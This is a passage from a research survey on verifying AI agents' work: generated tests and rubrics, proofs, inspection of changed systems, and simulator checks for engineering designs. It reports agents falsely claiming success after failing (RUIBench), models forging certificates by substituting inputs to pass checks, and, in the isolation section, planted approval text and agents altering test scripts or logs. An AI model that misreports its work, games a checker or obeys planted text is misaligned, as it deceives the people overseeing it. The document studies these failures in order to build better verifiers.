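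Tests did worse than reading the patch. A generated test has to run in the project's environment and separate good patches from bad ones. If all 16 patches pass, or if the agent fails to produce a working test, the choice among them is arbitrary. Scoring patches on 20 weighted criteria rarely produces so many ties. It also cost less, at $0.29 per bug for writing the criteria and scoring 16 patches, compared with $0.52 for tests. Raghavendra and colleagues found that combining the two worked better than either alone.

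Exploring the repository makes criteria more specific, but it can also make them too narrow. For one parser bug, the criterion written from the bug report alone requires a change to the code that handles relational operators. The criterion written after exploration requires a method called `visit_Compare` in a particular class. A judge can check that more easily, but a correct patch that solves the problem elsewhere would fail it. The developers' own fixes averaged only 0.82 on Sonnet's criteria, and lost points most often on criteria about where to make the changes.

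Patches that pass the tests sometimes deserve low scores. In the plotting library Matplotlib, one bug caused a crash when a function received no renderer, the object that draws the figure. One patch stopped the crash by returning an empty, zero-size box. It passed all the tests but scored low on the criteria because it didn't fix the cause. In a sample of such disagreements between tests and criteria, GPT-5 judged 54% of the failed criteria useful and 46% redundant, too specific or otherwise mistaken. People did not check these labels, so the split is only a rough guide.

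### Verifiers that agents write as programs

When an agent writes tests, they serve as a verifier that determines which patches pass. *VerifierBench* evaluates such verifiers by running them on hidden candidates. The agent writing a verifier receives the same instruction and environment as a solver would. Of the 222 tasks, 47 are bugs from SWE-bench Verified, and the rest involve tool calls or changes to a simulated system, such as a customer database.

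The hidden candidates include a reference solution, correct variants of it, ordinary mistakes, and attempts to fake success. Of these candidates, 1,566 are correct and 3,427 are wrong. To check the labels, the team ran each benchmark's official verifier on every candidate and looked into any disagreement. They also removed individual checks from the official verifiers and confirmed that at least one candidate's verdict changed, since otherwise the candidates couldn't be used to detect a missing check. This audit eliminated 45 of the original 267 tasks. In 35 of those, the program that read the official test results had counted skipped tests as passes.

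The table shows results for seven of the 19 models. All seven ran in the same harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. The first two columns are averages over the 47 bug-fixing tasks. The other columns are shares of all hidden candidates, calculated from the published counts.

| Model that wrote the verifiers | Correct patches passed | Wrong patches failed | False rejection, all tasks | No verdict on a correct candidate | False acceptance, all tasks |
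| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 79.5% | 97.5% | 22.6% | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.3% | 97.5% | 34.8% | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 93.2% | 20.8% | 15.6% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.4% | 95.6% | 30.7% | 2.1% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.5% | 95.6% | 40.5% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.8% | 78.5% | 37.6% | 6.4% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0% | 93.6% | 55.6% | 5.7% | 10.0% |

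Every model's verifiers were better at failing wrong patches than at passing correct ones, partly because failing is easy. A program that always prints FAIL rejects every wrong patch and resists every attack. GPT-5.1's verifiers did slightly worse than such a program, since they never passed a correct patch and sometimes gave no verdict. On the bug-fixing tasks, 17 of the 19 models accepted no attacks, but that alone is weak evidence that their verifiers can tell correct patches from wrong ones.

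The best verifiers could still be useful for selecting training data. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 patches and 200 are correct. At GPT-6 Astra's rates, its verifiers would pass about 157 of the correct patches and at most 20 of the wrong ones, so at least 88% of the selected patches would be correct. However, real agents' mistakes may be harder to detect than the benchmark's constructed ones, and the 43 correct patches that the verifiers reject may have something in common.

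The false rejections are heavily concentrated in certain tasks. In a separate run, GPT-6 Astra's verifiers passed all the correct candidates on 123 tasks, some of them on 23, and none on 76. Verifiers that failed every candidate, right or wrong, accounted for 94% of the false rejections. Generating more solutions would not help on those tasks, because the verifier would probably reject them too. An agent trained on these verdicts would learn nothing from about a third of the tasks. If a verifier's rule excludes one way of solving a problem, the agent would never be rewarded for using it.

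### A rule that rejected every correct patch

One of these verifiers checks patches meant to fix a bug in how Django builds certain database queries. GPT-6 Astra designed it to prevent patches from tampering with the tests. For example, a `conftest.py` file can change how a common Python test runner behaves. The verifier therefore rejects any patch that touches a file with one of several names, including `__init__.py`. But Python projects also use `__init__.py` for ordinary code, and Django defines its database fields in one of these files.

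Before submitting the verifier, the model wrote a correct patch, a wrong patch and an empty patch to test it. The correct patch changed another file, `query.py`. At first the tests failed for practical reasons, such as a badly formatted patch and an environment that had not been reset. The model fixed these problems until the correct patch passed and the other two failed. The verifier rejected all four correct patches in the hidden set before running any code, because they change the fields file. It also rejected all ten wrong patches, which made it look strict and reliable.

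To expose the mistake, the model needed to check whether the task forbids changes to `__init__.py`, then try a correct patch that changes that file. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed it, because the model had invented a patch in the place where it expected the fix to be, and its rule allowed changes there. More wrong patches would not have helped either, since the verifier correctly rejected those.

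The same model wrote a better verifier for this bug in a different harness, Claude Code. This verifier checked that the test files were unchanged, then ran a test of the reported bug and Django's existing query tests. It accepted all four correct patches and rejected all ten wrong ones. The correct patches that the model used to test this verifier also changed only `query.py`, so the verifier did better because of how it protected the tests, not because the model had tried a wider range of patches.

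The team found similar rules in other verifiers. Two verifiers for a Matplotlib bug rejected changes to the directory for 3D plotting code, where a correct fix belongs. The team chose these cases to explain known failures, so the cases don't show how common each kind of mistake is. Giving GPT-6 Astra more reasoning effort raised its score on bug-fixing tasks by only 1.4 to 3.8 points, depending on the harness.

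### Better instructions for writing verifiers

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such mistakes by changing the harness. Three of them also worked on VerifierBench, so the two projects are not fully independent. Veritas adds three things to OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The first is a list of the evidence the verifier will receive when it runs, with an instruction to check nothing else. The second is a searchable library of rules for fields such as finance and airline bookings, which Veritas doesn't use for bug fixes. The third is a set of nine principles for writing verifiers. Under these principles, the model should judge the required outcome rather than the details of the solution, and make each check as loose as possible while still separating correct solutions from incorrect ones.

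Zhang and colleagues measure agreement with the official tests by Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of candidates on which the two verdicts agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each verifier passes a candidate. If one candidate in three is correct, a verifier that rejects every candidate agrees with the official tests two-thirds of the time, but its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The team counts a missing verdict as a wrong one.

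Veritas scored 0.720 on 138 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in every harness. OpenCode without the additions scored 0.678, and pi, the best of the other harnesses, scored 0.693. A second run of Veritas on the same bugs scored 0.741, so the first run's lead over pi is not much larger than the difference between the two runs. The team had also used these bugs while designing Veritas. When the team added the same three components to Claude Code, its score fell from 0.557 to 0.524. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's own Codex harness scored 0.720 and Veritas scored 0.692.

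Most of the benefit on bug fixes came from having a working verifier at all. Without the list of evidence, the number of candidates with no verdict rose from 15 to 46, while agreement on the rest barely changed. The gains were larger on two sets of command-line tasks that the team had not used to design Veritas. On Terminal-Bench, one of the two, agreement rose from 0.336 with plain OpenCode to 0.465 with Veritas. But Veritas still passed only 45% of the reference solutions there, so false rejection remained its main problem.

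One of the command-line tasks shows how a verifier can test a program without being given the correct answers. The task is to write a function that locates damage in a metal plate from twelve sensors' signals. The agent that writes the verifier has recordings only from an undamaged plate. Plain OpenCode's verifier ran the function on those recordings and checked only that it returned a point somewhere on the plate, so a placeholder that always returns the centre passed. The verifier from Veritas altered the recordings to imitate damage at three chosen points and required an answer within 3 centimetres of each. The placeholder was 5.7 centimetres off and failed. This test is fairly strong if the altered signals resemble those of real damage, because the simulated damage has known locations.

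Zhang and colleagues also found faults in tests written by people. In DeepSWE, another set of programming tasks, they removed one block of changes at a time from the reference patch. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still got full marks because the tests never exercise the missing part. Zhang and colleagues cite other researchers who found that the tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified accept wrong patches. Since this section's other measurements use test results as labels, some patches labelled correct must be wrong.

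### From tests to proofs

A proof can cover the inputs that tests miss, but it shows only that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. Consider a Python function that is supposed to return the largest number in a list:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

It gives the right answer for `[3, 1, 2]`, `[7]` and `[4, 4]`, and would pass any number of tests with positive numbers. For `[-5, -2]` it returns 0, which is not in the list. The same function in Lean, with two possible specifications, looks like this:

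```lean
def largest : List ℤ → ℤ
  | [] => 0
  | x :: xs => max x (largest xs)

def AtLeastAll (m : ℤ) (xs : List ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ x ∈ xs, x ≤ m

def IsLargest (m : ℤ) (xs : List ℤ) : Prop :=
  m ∈ xs ∧ AtLeastAll m xs
```

The function returns 0 for an empty list. For a list that starts with `x`, it returns the larger of `x` and the result for the rest. `AtLeastAll` requires that no number in the list exceeds the result `m`, and `IsLargest` also requires `m` to be in the list.

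The faulty function satisfies `AtLeastAll` for every list of integers. The property holds for an empty list because there are no numbers to check. Adding a number at the front makes the function return the larger of that number and the earlier result, so the new result is still at least as large as every number in the list. Lean would accept this argument as a proof by induction, and the wrong program would count as verified. A program that sums the absolute values of the numbers would also count as verified.

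`IsLargest` excludes both programs, and `[-5, -2]` is a counterexample for each. But no program can satisfy `IsLargest` for every list, because an empty list contains no numbers. A specification can therefore be too strict, like the verifiers that failed every patch, as well as too weak. If we require `IsLargest` only for non-empty lists, a version of the function that starts from the first number instead of 0 satisfies it, and a proof covers all such lists.

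The proof still covers only the Lean function. Python lists can contain the value NaN ("not a number"), which results from undefined calculations. Every comparison `x > NaN` is false, so if NaN comes first, the corrected Python function returns NaN whatever else is in the list. This case can't arise in the Lean version, which handles only integers. Someone has to decide whether that difference matters for the program in use.

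Models have become good at proving specifications they are given. In a thesis from May 2026, GPT-5.4 proved 95.0% of 423 specifications, with 50 model calls for each. The VeriBench benchmark tests a longer task, in which the model has to translate a Python program into Lean, state what the program should do, and prove that statement. An error at any stage spoils the result, so a model that got the translation right 80% of the time, the specification 70% and the proof 95% would complete the whole task only 53% of the time if the errors were independent.

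Repeated attempts also help a model more with proofs than with specifications or translations. A model can keep trying until Lean accepts a proof. If each attempt had only a 6% chance of success, independently of the others, 50 attempts would produce a proof about 95% of the time. No comparable program can detect that a specification is too weak or that a translation has changed the code's behaviour. A model could write 50 specifications, but it would then have to judge which one expresses what the user wanted. Choosing the one that is easiest to prove would favour weak statements such as `AtLeastAll`.

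Translation is even harder for a real repository. Ugare and Chandra consider fully formal methods impractical for arbitrary repositories, because someone would first have to define the behaviour of every language and framework involved. For example, a model that treats `format` as Python's built-in function could translate the Django patch for two-digit years into Lean and correctly prove that 476 becomes "76". The real patch would still crash, and only running it or reading Django's own definition of `format` would reveal the error.

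## Checking an agent's work by inspecting the system it changed

An agent's patch is text, so a verifier can read all of it. Other agents rename files, edit slides or update customer accounts, and their output is the changed system. A verifier can judge this work from the run record, the log of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. It can also inspect the system itself.

### A cancellation that never took effect

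Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel order 4127. The agent sends the shop's database two commands:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE id = 4127;
```

The database replies `UPDATE 1`, meaning that one row changed, and the agent reports that it has cancelled the order. But `BEGIN` opened a transaction, a group of changes that becomes permanent only when the client sends `COMMIT`. The agent disconnects without sending it, so the database discards the change. A verifier can discover this by opening a new connection and running one query:

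```sql
SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = 4127;
```

The result is `open`. A careful reader might have noticed the missing `COMMIT` in the run record, but only if the record lists every command. If the agent had called a `cancel_order` tool that sends these commands and returns "success", the record would not show the fault.

The query checks only one row. If the agent had committed the change but left out the `WHERE` clause, it would have cancelled every order in the table, and the query would still have returned `cancelled`. To catch that, the verifier has to compare the whole table with a copy from before the run. Neither check can show whether the agent asked the customer to confirm first; only the run record might.

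Agents often report success after failing. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, Claude Code claimed to have finished the task in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 70.9%. A fresh judge shown only the final images the agents had already received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, so in most of these cases the agent had evidence of its failure but didn't use it.

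Run records also lose detail when software shortens them. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) took runs that a verifier had judged correctly and hid part of each record. When one summary action replaced several operations, 31% of the correct verdicts became wrong or disappeared. About the same share was lost when a second agent did part of the work out of view, and 20% were lost when a marker replaced some of the earlier history. Restoring the hidden detail recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. In a smaller trial, asking the verifier again with the same shortened record recovered 23% to 33%, so some of the recovery is due to variation between attempts.

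### From Agent-as-a-Judge to AJ-Bench

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues introduced the idea of judging one agent with another in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024). They wrote 55 AI programming tasks with 365 requirements and had three experts decide which requirements each coding agent had met. Their judge, which could find and read the files an agent had produced, agreed with the experts about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for one-shot judging. The judge took about two hours and cost about $31, while the experts took 86 hours and cost $1,297.

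The 70% is less impressive than it sounds. The two best coding agents met only about 29% of the requirements, so a judge that marked every requirement as unmet would have agreed with the experts on about 71% of them. If each requirement is scored regardless of whether earlier ones were met, the agents' score rises to 44% and that judge's agreement with the experts falls to 56%.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the test beyond programming in *AJ-Bench*, a benchmark with 155 tasks and 516 records of agent runs. They labelled each run a success or a failure. The agent looks for information on the web in search tasks, works with files or a PostgreSQL database in data tasks, and works with slides, documents or spreadsheets in office tasks. For data and office tasks, the benchmark repeats the recorded actions in a fresh environment to recreate the state the agent left behind, which the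 judge can then query. For search tasks, the judge browses the web.

The labels for data and office tasks come from test scripts, which the team checked by hand. Human annotators labelled the deep search records, which involve following a chain of facts. Six language models labelled the 27 wide search records, which involve collecting many items, by majority vote.

The table gives F1 with correct work as the positive class. The "pass everything" column is the F1 a judge would get by accepting every record, calculated from the published error rates.

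| F1 | Records | Pass everything | GPT-5 mini, one-shot | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, one-shot | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide search | 27 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Deep search | 156 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Files | 129 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Database | 100 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Slides | 42 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
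| Documents | 24 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Spreadsheets | 38 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Average | 516 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Because of the cost, Shi and colleagues ran only GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools on the whole benchmark. Tools raised the average F1 of both models by 0.13, to 0.72 for GPT-5 mini and 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. *AJ-Bench* gives 0.72 as the average for judges with tools, but this is GPT-5 mini's score alone. The paper also reports that its judges with tools consistently beat the best one-shot judges, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with them.

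The one-shot scores are a poor baseline. A judge that passed everything would have an F1 of 0.67, and only four of the 13 one-shot judges scored higher. F1 favors lenient judges here because it doesn't count correct rejections of failed work.

With tools, DeepSeek still accepted 49% of the failed file runs and 57% of the failed database runs. On files, tools reduced its false rejection rate from 30% to 9% but left false acceptance almost unchanged. On deep search, false rejection fell from 49% to 17%, while false acceptance rose from 21% to 36%. Tools made these judges much better at recognising good work, but on files and databases they would still pass about half of the failures.

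### Why judges with tools still made mistakes

In more than 90% of DeepSeek's errors as a judge of file and database tasks, it had called suitable tools but misread the output or drawn the wrong conclusion from it. One task was to find all files with duplicate content and move them to another folder. The agent moved one file from each pair. The judge compared the files, found seven pairs and saw that one copy of each was still in the original folder. It considered the stricter reading, under which both copies must move, but called the agent's reading "defensible" and passed the run. The official test uses the stricter reading, though a person might well have agreed with the judge.

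In another case, the agent had to find a paper and rename its file to `answer.html`. The judge searched for that file, found it missing and wrote that the agent had not created it. The recorded verdict was still a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of tokens or that the software extracted an earlier, incorrect verdict.

Tools made some judges worse. With them, Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on files fell from 0.70 to 0.63. The team also rebuilt the judge in ReAct, a framework that makes the model write out its reasoning before each action. In ReAct, GPT-5 mini scored 0.51 on wide search, against 0.61 for one-shot judging, while DeepSeek's score on slides rose from 0.83 to 0.95. A difference like that is hard to interpret with only 42 slide records. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's slide score in the original framework runs from 0.67 to 0.99.

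More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5 mini averaged 0.72 at low reasoning effort, 0.76 at medium and 0.74 at high, and DeepSeek scored 0.77 with or without its reasoning mode. Allowing more rounds of tool use did raise F1 in the areas the team tested, and the first few extra rounds produced the largest gains.

The best evidence for judging office work depended on the type of file. The team gave judges a screenshot, the accessibility tree (a text description of what is on the screen), or both. Screenshots alone worked best for documents, but judges needed both for spreadsheets. For slides, adding a screenshot to the tree made little difference.

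### Access to the state or choice of checks

Unlike a one-shot judge, a judge with tools in AJ-Bench can see the final state and choose what to inspect. The benchmark does not include a one-shot judge that receives a printout of the final state, so it cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Two other studies come closer to separating them.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of checking an agent's work on 120 desktop tasks, using the same checklist for both. In the first, a judge read the agent's actions, picked the steps that seemed relevant to each requirement and looked at screenshots from those steps. It could ask for more screenshots but couldn't read the application's state. In the second, programs read that state directly, for example from a saved file or a browser's profile database, but didn't choose which evidence to examine. The programs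 agreed with human verdicts on 113 tasks and the judge on 95.

Screenshots can hide small but important mistakes. If an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the sheet may look almost right, but a program that reads the cells will find one of them empty. Correct work can also be marked as a failure. In a case from *VeriCUA* (2026), an agent queued media in the requested order, but two judges failed the run. The *VeriCUA* verifier passed it after reading the queue from the app's playback database.

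The comparison favours the programs in one respect, because Wei and colleagues kept only tasks that programs could check completely and excluded 17 that also required visual judgement. In a diagram, for instance, a program may detect the boxes and the arrow but not whether the arrow connects the right boxes.

The programs also needed a lot of agentic work before they became reliable. An AI agent wrote and tested them. The team ran 450 simple tasks and compared the programs' verdicts with those of a language model that inspected each run. They traced 76 disagreements to faults in the programs and repaired 68 of them automatically. Before these repairs, the programs matched the human verdicts on 85.2% of the tasks, or about 102 of 120. The repairs therefore account for 11 of the 18 tasks by which the programs beat the judge.

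*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) compared five verifiers that differed in what they could access. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had carried out 100 personal-assistant tasks, and people had judged the results on 2,586 criteria. All five verifiers used GPT-5.6 Sol and could read the agent's final response. The table gives F1 with unmet criteria as the positive class, so a verifier that marked every criterion as unmet would score about 0.46.

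| Verifier | How it gathers evidence | Final state | Run record | F1 | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sauron | Chooses queries | Yes | Yes | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | Chooses queries | Yes | No | 0.92 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Compares copies from before and after | Yes | No | 0.92 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | Reads the response | No | No | 0.65 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Follows a set workflow | Yes | Yes | 0.52 | $235 |

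Gandalf and Archipelago both have access to the final state but not the run record, and only Gandalf chooses what to inspect. They scored the same, so in this comparison choosing what to inspect did not improve accuracy, but it cut the cost by about four-fifths. The much larger gap between these two and Autorubric fits the view that access to the state matters most. However, Agent-as-a-Judge had access to everything and scored lowest, perhaps because it was built for programming tasks.

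Sauron, the team's verifier, groups criteria that depend on the same evidence and searches the state and run record with queries that return only short extracts. In one task, the agent had to update a savings report. One query found an Amazon total of $1,147 in the saved report, and another found $1,832.48 in the account data the agent had retrieved. A verifier has to read both to detect the mismatch. Before Sauron uses a finding in a verdict, it checks the finding against its source. It compares exact values mechanically and sends interpretations to a separate model that receives only the claim and the cited passage.

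Across eight language models, Sauron beat Gandalf by an average of 0.03 at about 20% lower cost. However, Gandalf can't read the run record. To measure how much that matters, Sanayei and colleagues removed Sauron's access to the record, and its F1 fell by 0.15 on a test set of 860 criteria. Removing the checks on its findings lowered F1 by only 0.03. Giving it the full record instead of short extracts raised F1 by 0.01 and tripled the cost, so using extracts mainly saves money. The test set included artificial faults, many of which are visible only in the run record, so 0.15 probably overstates the record's value in ordinary work.

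Differences in access also did not explain the results on failures like the uncancelled order. Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in some runs and paired each faulty run with a clean copy. Sauron and Archipelago caught every fault in which a write left the state unchanged, with no false alarms. But when Gandalf received the full run record as well as the state, it flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. Having both sources did not make Gandalf compare them the way Sauron does.

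In *Fara-1.5* (2026), a program always compares the database row by row before and after the run, and a language model then decides whether the differences are exactly the requested change. For the uncancelled order, the list of differences would be empty. For the missing `WHERE` clause, it would contain every order that was not already cancelled. According to *Fara-1.5*, this method produces fewer wrong labels than a model that judges the run record step by step.

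A verifier that reads the system's state correctly must still work out what the user wanted. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 criteria on which Sauron disagreed with human annotators and found that 62 of the disagreements were about how to interpret the criterion, not what the evidence showed. In 48 cases, Sauron was stricter than the annotators.

### Checking before an action takes effect

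A check at the end is too late if the agent has already sent an email or paid a bill. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes BlackSwan, a method that checks each action that would change something before it runs. The model that proposed the action also verifies it. It first states what the action should achieve, then lists specific ways the action could be wrong, and finally tests each suspicion using earlier observations or new read-only code. If it confirms any suspicion, it withholds the action and drafts another. Suspicions that it can't resolve don't block the action.

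For example, a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent finds the correct bill and guest list, so a check of only those two would let the payment requests go out. If the model instead checks whether everyone on the list came, it has a reason to search the messages, where it finds that one guest cancelled.

The team tested BlackSwan on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps with 457 functions that an agent can call. On the 417 harder tasks, Qwen3.5-27B completed 58.4% without checks and 84.7% with BlackSwan. With ACCORD, an earlier method that looks for evidence in favour of each action, it completed 63.5% in the team's reconstruction, while the original ACCORD paper reported 69.8%.

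In an ablation with the model's reasoning mode off, the model completed 81.6% of the harder tasks when it wrote down its suspicions before testing them, and 76.0% when it instead wrote down conditions to confirm. It completed about 73% when it formed either kind of question during testing. All four versions could read the same data, so the choice of what to look for made a difference of up to nine points. Access may matter more when a verifier couldn't otherwise see the state, but the quality of its questions also matters once it has access.

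BlackSwan can't directly check an action that the agent forgets to propose, and missing changes were the most common error, at 16.1 per 100 tasks. It can still catch them when the agent proposes to end the task. It rejected that step in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones, so it missed most failures. On three of the four models tested, BlackSwan used between 1.5 and 9.4 times as much computation as the unchecked agent and completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks. On the fourth, which completed 77.5% of tasks without BlackSwan, the completion rate rose by only six percentage points.

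### Isolating the verifier

A verifier that inspects an agent's work reads text and runs files that the agent may have written. A document could contain the sentence "An administrator has already approved this task", and a language model might treat it as an instruction or as evidence. A spreadsheet might contain a macro that runs when the verifier opens it. An agent trained to get high scores could also learn to alter the test script or the log. A faulty script can also do damage by accident, for example by deleting the wrong folder when the verifier runs it.

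The verifier should treat everything in the agent's environment as data to examine, and keep its instructions and checking programs where the agent can't change them. It should work on a copy, without passwords or network access it doesn't need. For a database, it can use a read-only account. This protects the evidence, because a verifier that accidentally changes a row may then judge its own change. Some actions that look like reading still have effects, such as opening an email, which marks it as read, so the system has to enforce the restriction rather than rely on the verifier's instructions alone.

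Isolation takes machines and time. In AJ-Bench, each of the 104 office records runs on its own cloud machine. Shi and colleagues tested each judge three times, which requires 312 runs per judge. If preparing each machine took two minutes, preparation alone would take more than ten machine-hours. Repeating the recorded actions must also lead to the same final state each time, so they dropped office tasks in which pop-up windows or other changes prevented this.

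A verifier can't copy some systems. If an agent issues a refund through an outside payment company, the verifier can copy the shop's database but not the payment company's. It then has to query the real service with read-only access or use a stand-in that might behave differently.

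## Checking engineering designs with simulators

Engineers usually want to check a bracket, a mooring line or a factory before anyone builds it. A verifier can do this by simulating a model of the design and comparing the prediction with the requirement.

### Five stages of a simulator check

To check a design with a simulator, the verifier builds a model of the design, sets conditions such as loads and supports, runs the simulator until the solution converges, extracts a quantity from the results, and compares it with the requirement. Many simulators solve their equations by successive approximation, and the solution has converged when further steps hardly change it.

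Suppose a solid steel bar, 50 mm square and one metre long, sticks out from a wall. It must carry 2,000 newtons at its free end, roughly the weight of 200 kg, without sagging more than 5 mm. If we ignore the bar's own weight, the sag is

$$\delta=\frac{FL^3}{3EI},\qquad I=\frac{h^4}{12}$$

Here $F$ is the load, $L$ the length, $E$ the stiffness of steel (200 gigapascals) and $h$ the side of the square. The formula gives 6.4 mm, so the bar fails, but each mistake in this table would make it pass.

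| Stage | Mistake | Reported sag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build the model | Enter the bar as 60 mm square | 3.1 mm |
| Set the conditions | Apply 1,000 newtons | 3.2 mm |
| Run to convergence | Stop while the estimate is still rising | 4.0 mm, say |
| Extract a quantity | Read the sag halfway along the bar | 2.0 mm |
| Compare with the requirement | Enter the limit as 5 cm | 6.4 mm |

A simulator may complete the run in all of these cases. For example, a 60 mm bar is reasonable to simulate, and the input doesn't show that the designer specified 50 mm.

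### Inspecting the saved model and its results

In *OceanCoder*, Xue, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often such mistakes get through. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to write programs for OrcaFlex, a simulator for mooring lines, pipelines and other offshore equipment. One of the generated programs simulates two cables lowering a 65-tonne load to the seabed. The task specified cables 70 mm in diameter, but the program used 55 mm cables with little more than half the required stiffness. OrcaFlex still completed the simulation, but the load touched the seabed at 35.08 seconds instead of 36.01, and the peak contact force was 37% too high.

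The verifier has three layers, all ordinary code with no language model. The first opens the model file that OrcaFlex saved and checks its geometry, materials, connections, loads and supports against the task. The saved file is better evidence than the program's source code because it holds the settings the solver actually used.

The second layer checks that the required analysis finished. A static problem must have reached equilibrium, a dynamic simulation must have covered the whole period, and a lowering operation must have gone through its stages in order.

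The third layer recomputes the requested quantities from the saved results where possible, and compares them with a reference solution. One program built the right model and would pass the first two layers, but it reported a force of +607 kilonewtons when the requested direction made it −607.

To test the verifier, Xue and colleagues inspected 100 generated programs by hand and judged 48 valid and 52 invalid.

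| Check | Invalid programs accepted (of 52) | Valid programs rejected (of 48) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program runs | 22 | 0 |
| It runs and the saved model matches the task | 6 | 0 |
| The raw output matches the reference | 0 | 13 |
| All three layers | 0 | 0 |

The raw comparison rejected ten valid programs because of labels with no physical meaning and two because they expressed the same direction as a different angle. It rejected the last because it gave a different time for the peak of a motion that was almost zero. The full verifier ignores such labels, converts equivalent angles to one form and applies a tolerance to each number.

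The raw comparison with the reference solution also caught every invalid program, without any inspection of the saved model. In this sample, the reference solution therefore accounts for most of the detection that might seem to come from inspecting the model. A new design has no reference solution, so the verifier would have no known answer for the final comparison. It could still compare the saved model with the task and recompute the reported force, which would catch the wrong sign.

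Zero errors in a sample of this size is consistent with a fairly high error rate. If the underlying false acceptance rate is $p$ and the 52 invalid programs are a random sample, the chance of accepting none of them is $(1-p)^{52}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 5.6%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. But 30 of the 52 programs never ran, so any verifier would have rejected them. The verifier also rejected the 22 that ran, which gives an upper limit of about 13% for invalid programs that run.

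Xue and colleagues designed both the verifier and the audit, so a kind of mistake that they overlooked could escape both. The audit also provides little evidence about realistic offshore projects. It included 11 tasks based on such projects, but none of the programs for those tasks ran.

Checking only that a program runs is much less reliable when a task changes the structure of a familiar problem than when it changes only the numbers. In one pass through the full benchmark, the trained model wrote 344 programs that ran for the number-only tasks, and 314 of them were correct. For the structural tasks, 123 programs ran and only 27 were correct. ChatGPT-6 Sol, which had no special training for OrcaFlex, wrote programs that ran for 28% of all tasks and correct programs for 8%.

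The verifier also supplied rewards for training. A program earned 0.1 if its code passed the initial checks, 0.4 if it also ran and saved a usable model, and 1 if it passed everything. Training with these rewards raised the share of tasks completed from 46.8% to 51.4%, while rewarding only full success left it at 46.5%. Training again used GRPO, which needs attempts with different rewards. The intermediate rewards can provide those differences even when every attempt fails.

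### Letting the model supply the quantity under test

A verifier can calculate correctly and still approve a design that differs from the one specified. Suppose the goal is to confirm that a filter with a fixed resistance of 1,000 ohms and a fixed capacitance of 1 microfarad has a cutoff frequency of 1,000 hertz. The cutoff is $1/(2\pi RC)$, or about 159 hertz, so the model should report that the goal is impossible. But if the verifier takes the resistance from the model, the model can submit 159 ohms, and the verifier will correctly compute a cutoff of about 1,000 hertz and pass the filter.

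Vyas and Stoev (2026), in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, call this forging a certificate. Their most detailed test involves two orbiting bodies of 36 and 29 solar masses. The goal is to verify that their chirp mass, a combination of the two masses that governs the gravitational waves they emit, is 50 solar masses, when the correct value is 28.1. A model can get a false pass by, for example, replacing both masses with 57.4. When the checker accepted masses from the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash got false passes in 10 of 15 trials on three goals of this kind.

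Their alternative, PHACT, takes the fixed quantities from the goal and lets the model choose only the remaining variables. The checker calculates the quantity under test itself. Vyas and Stoev ran 80 trials of PHACT with two language models and impossible goals from five fields, including filters and drone rotors, and saw no false passes.

Under PHACT the model has no way to submit different masses. This design is stronger evidence than the 80 trials, which repeat a small number of goals and mainly test whether the code implements the restriction correctly. The restriction doesn't protect against an error in reading the goal. If the software stored 63 instead of 36, the checker would give a correct verdict on the wrong pair.

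Without a checker, Gemini produced false designs for 7 of 25 impossible goals, and still did so for 2 of 25 when the prompt allowed it to answer "impossible". On 50 achievable goals, it produced 26 valid designs without the checker and 44 with it. Most of the six failures with the checker were timeouts or runs that ended without a verdict.

### Results from before the last edit

A simulation result also becomes out of date when an agent finds a fault and changes the design, because the result applies to the old version. In *Post-Edit Re-Verification in Simulator-Backed Engineering Agents*, Zhu, Tong and Ren (2026) tested whether agents run the simulator again after such a change.

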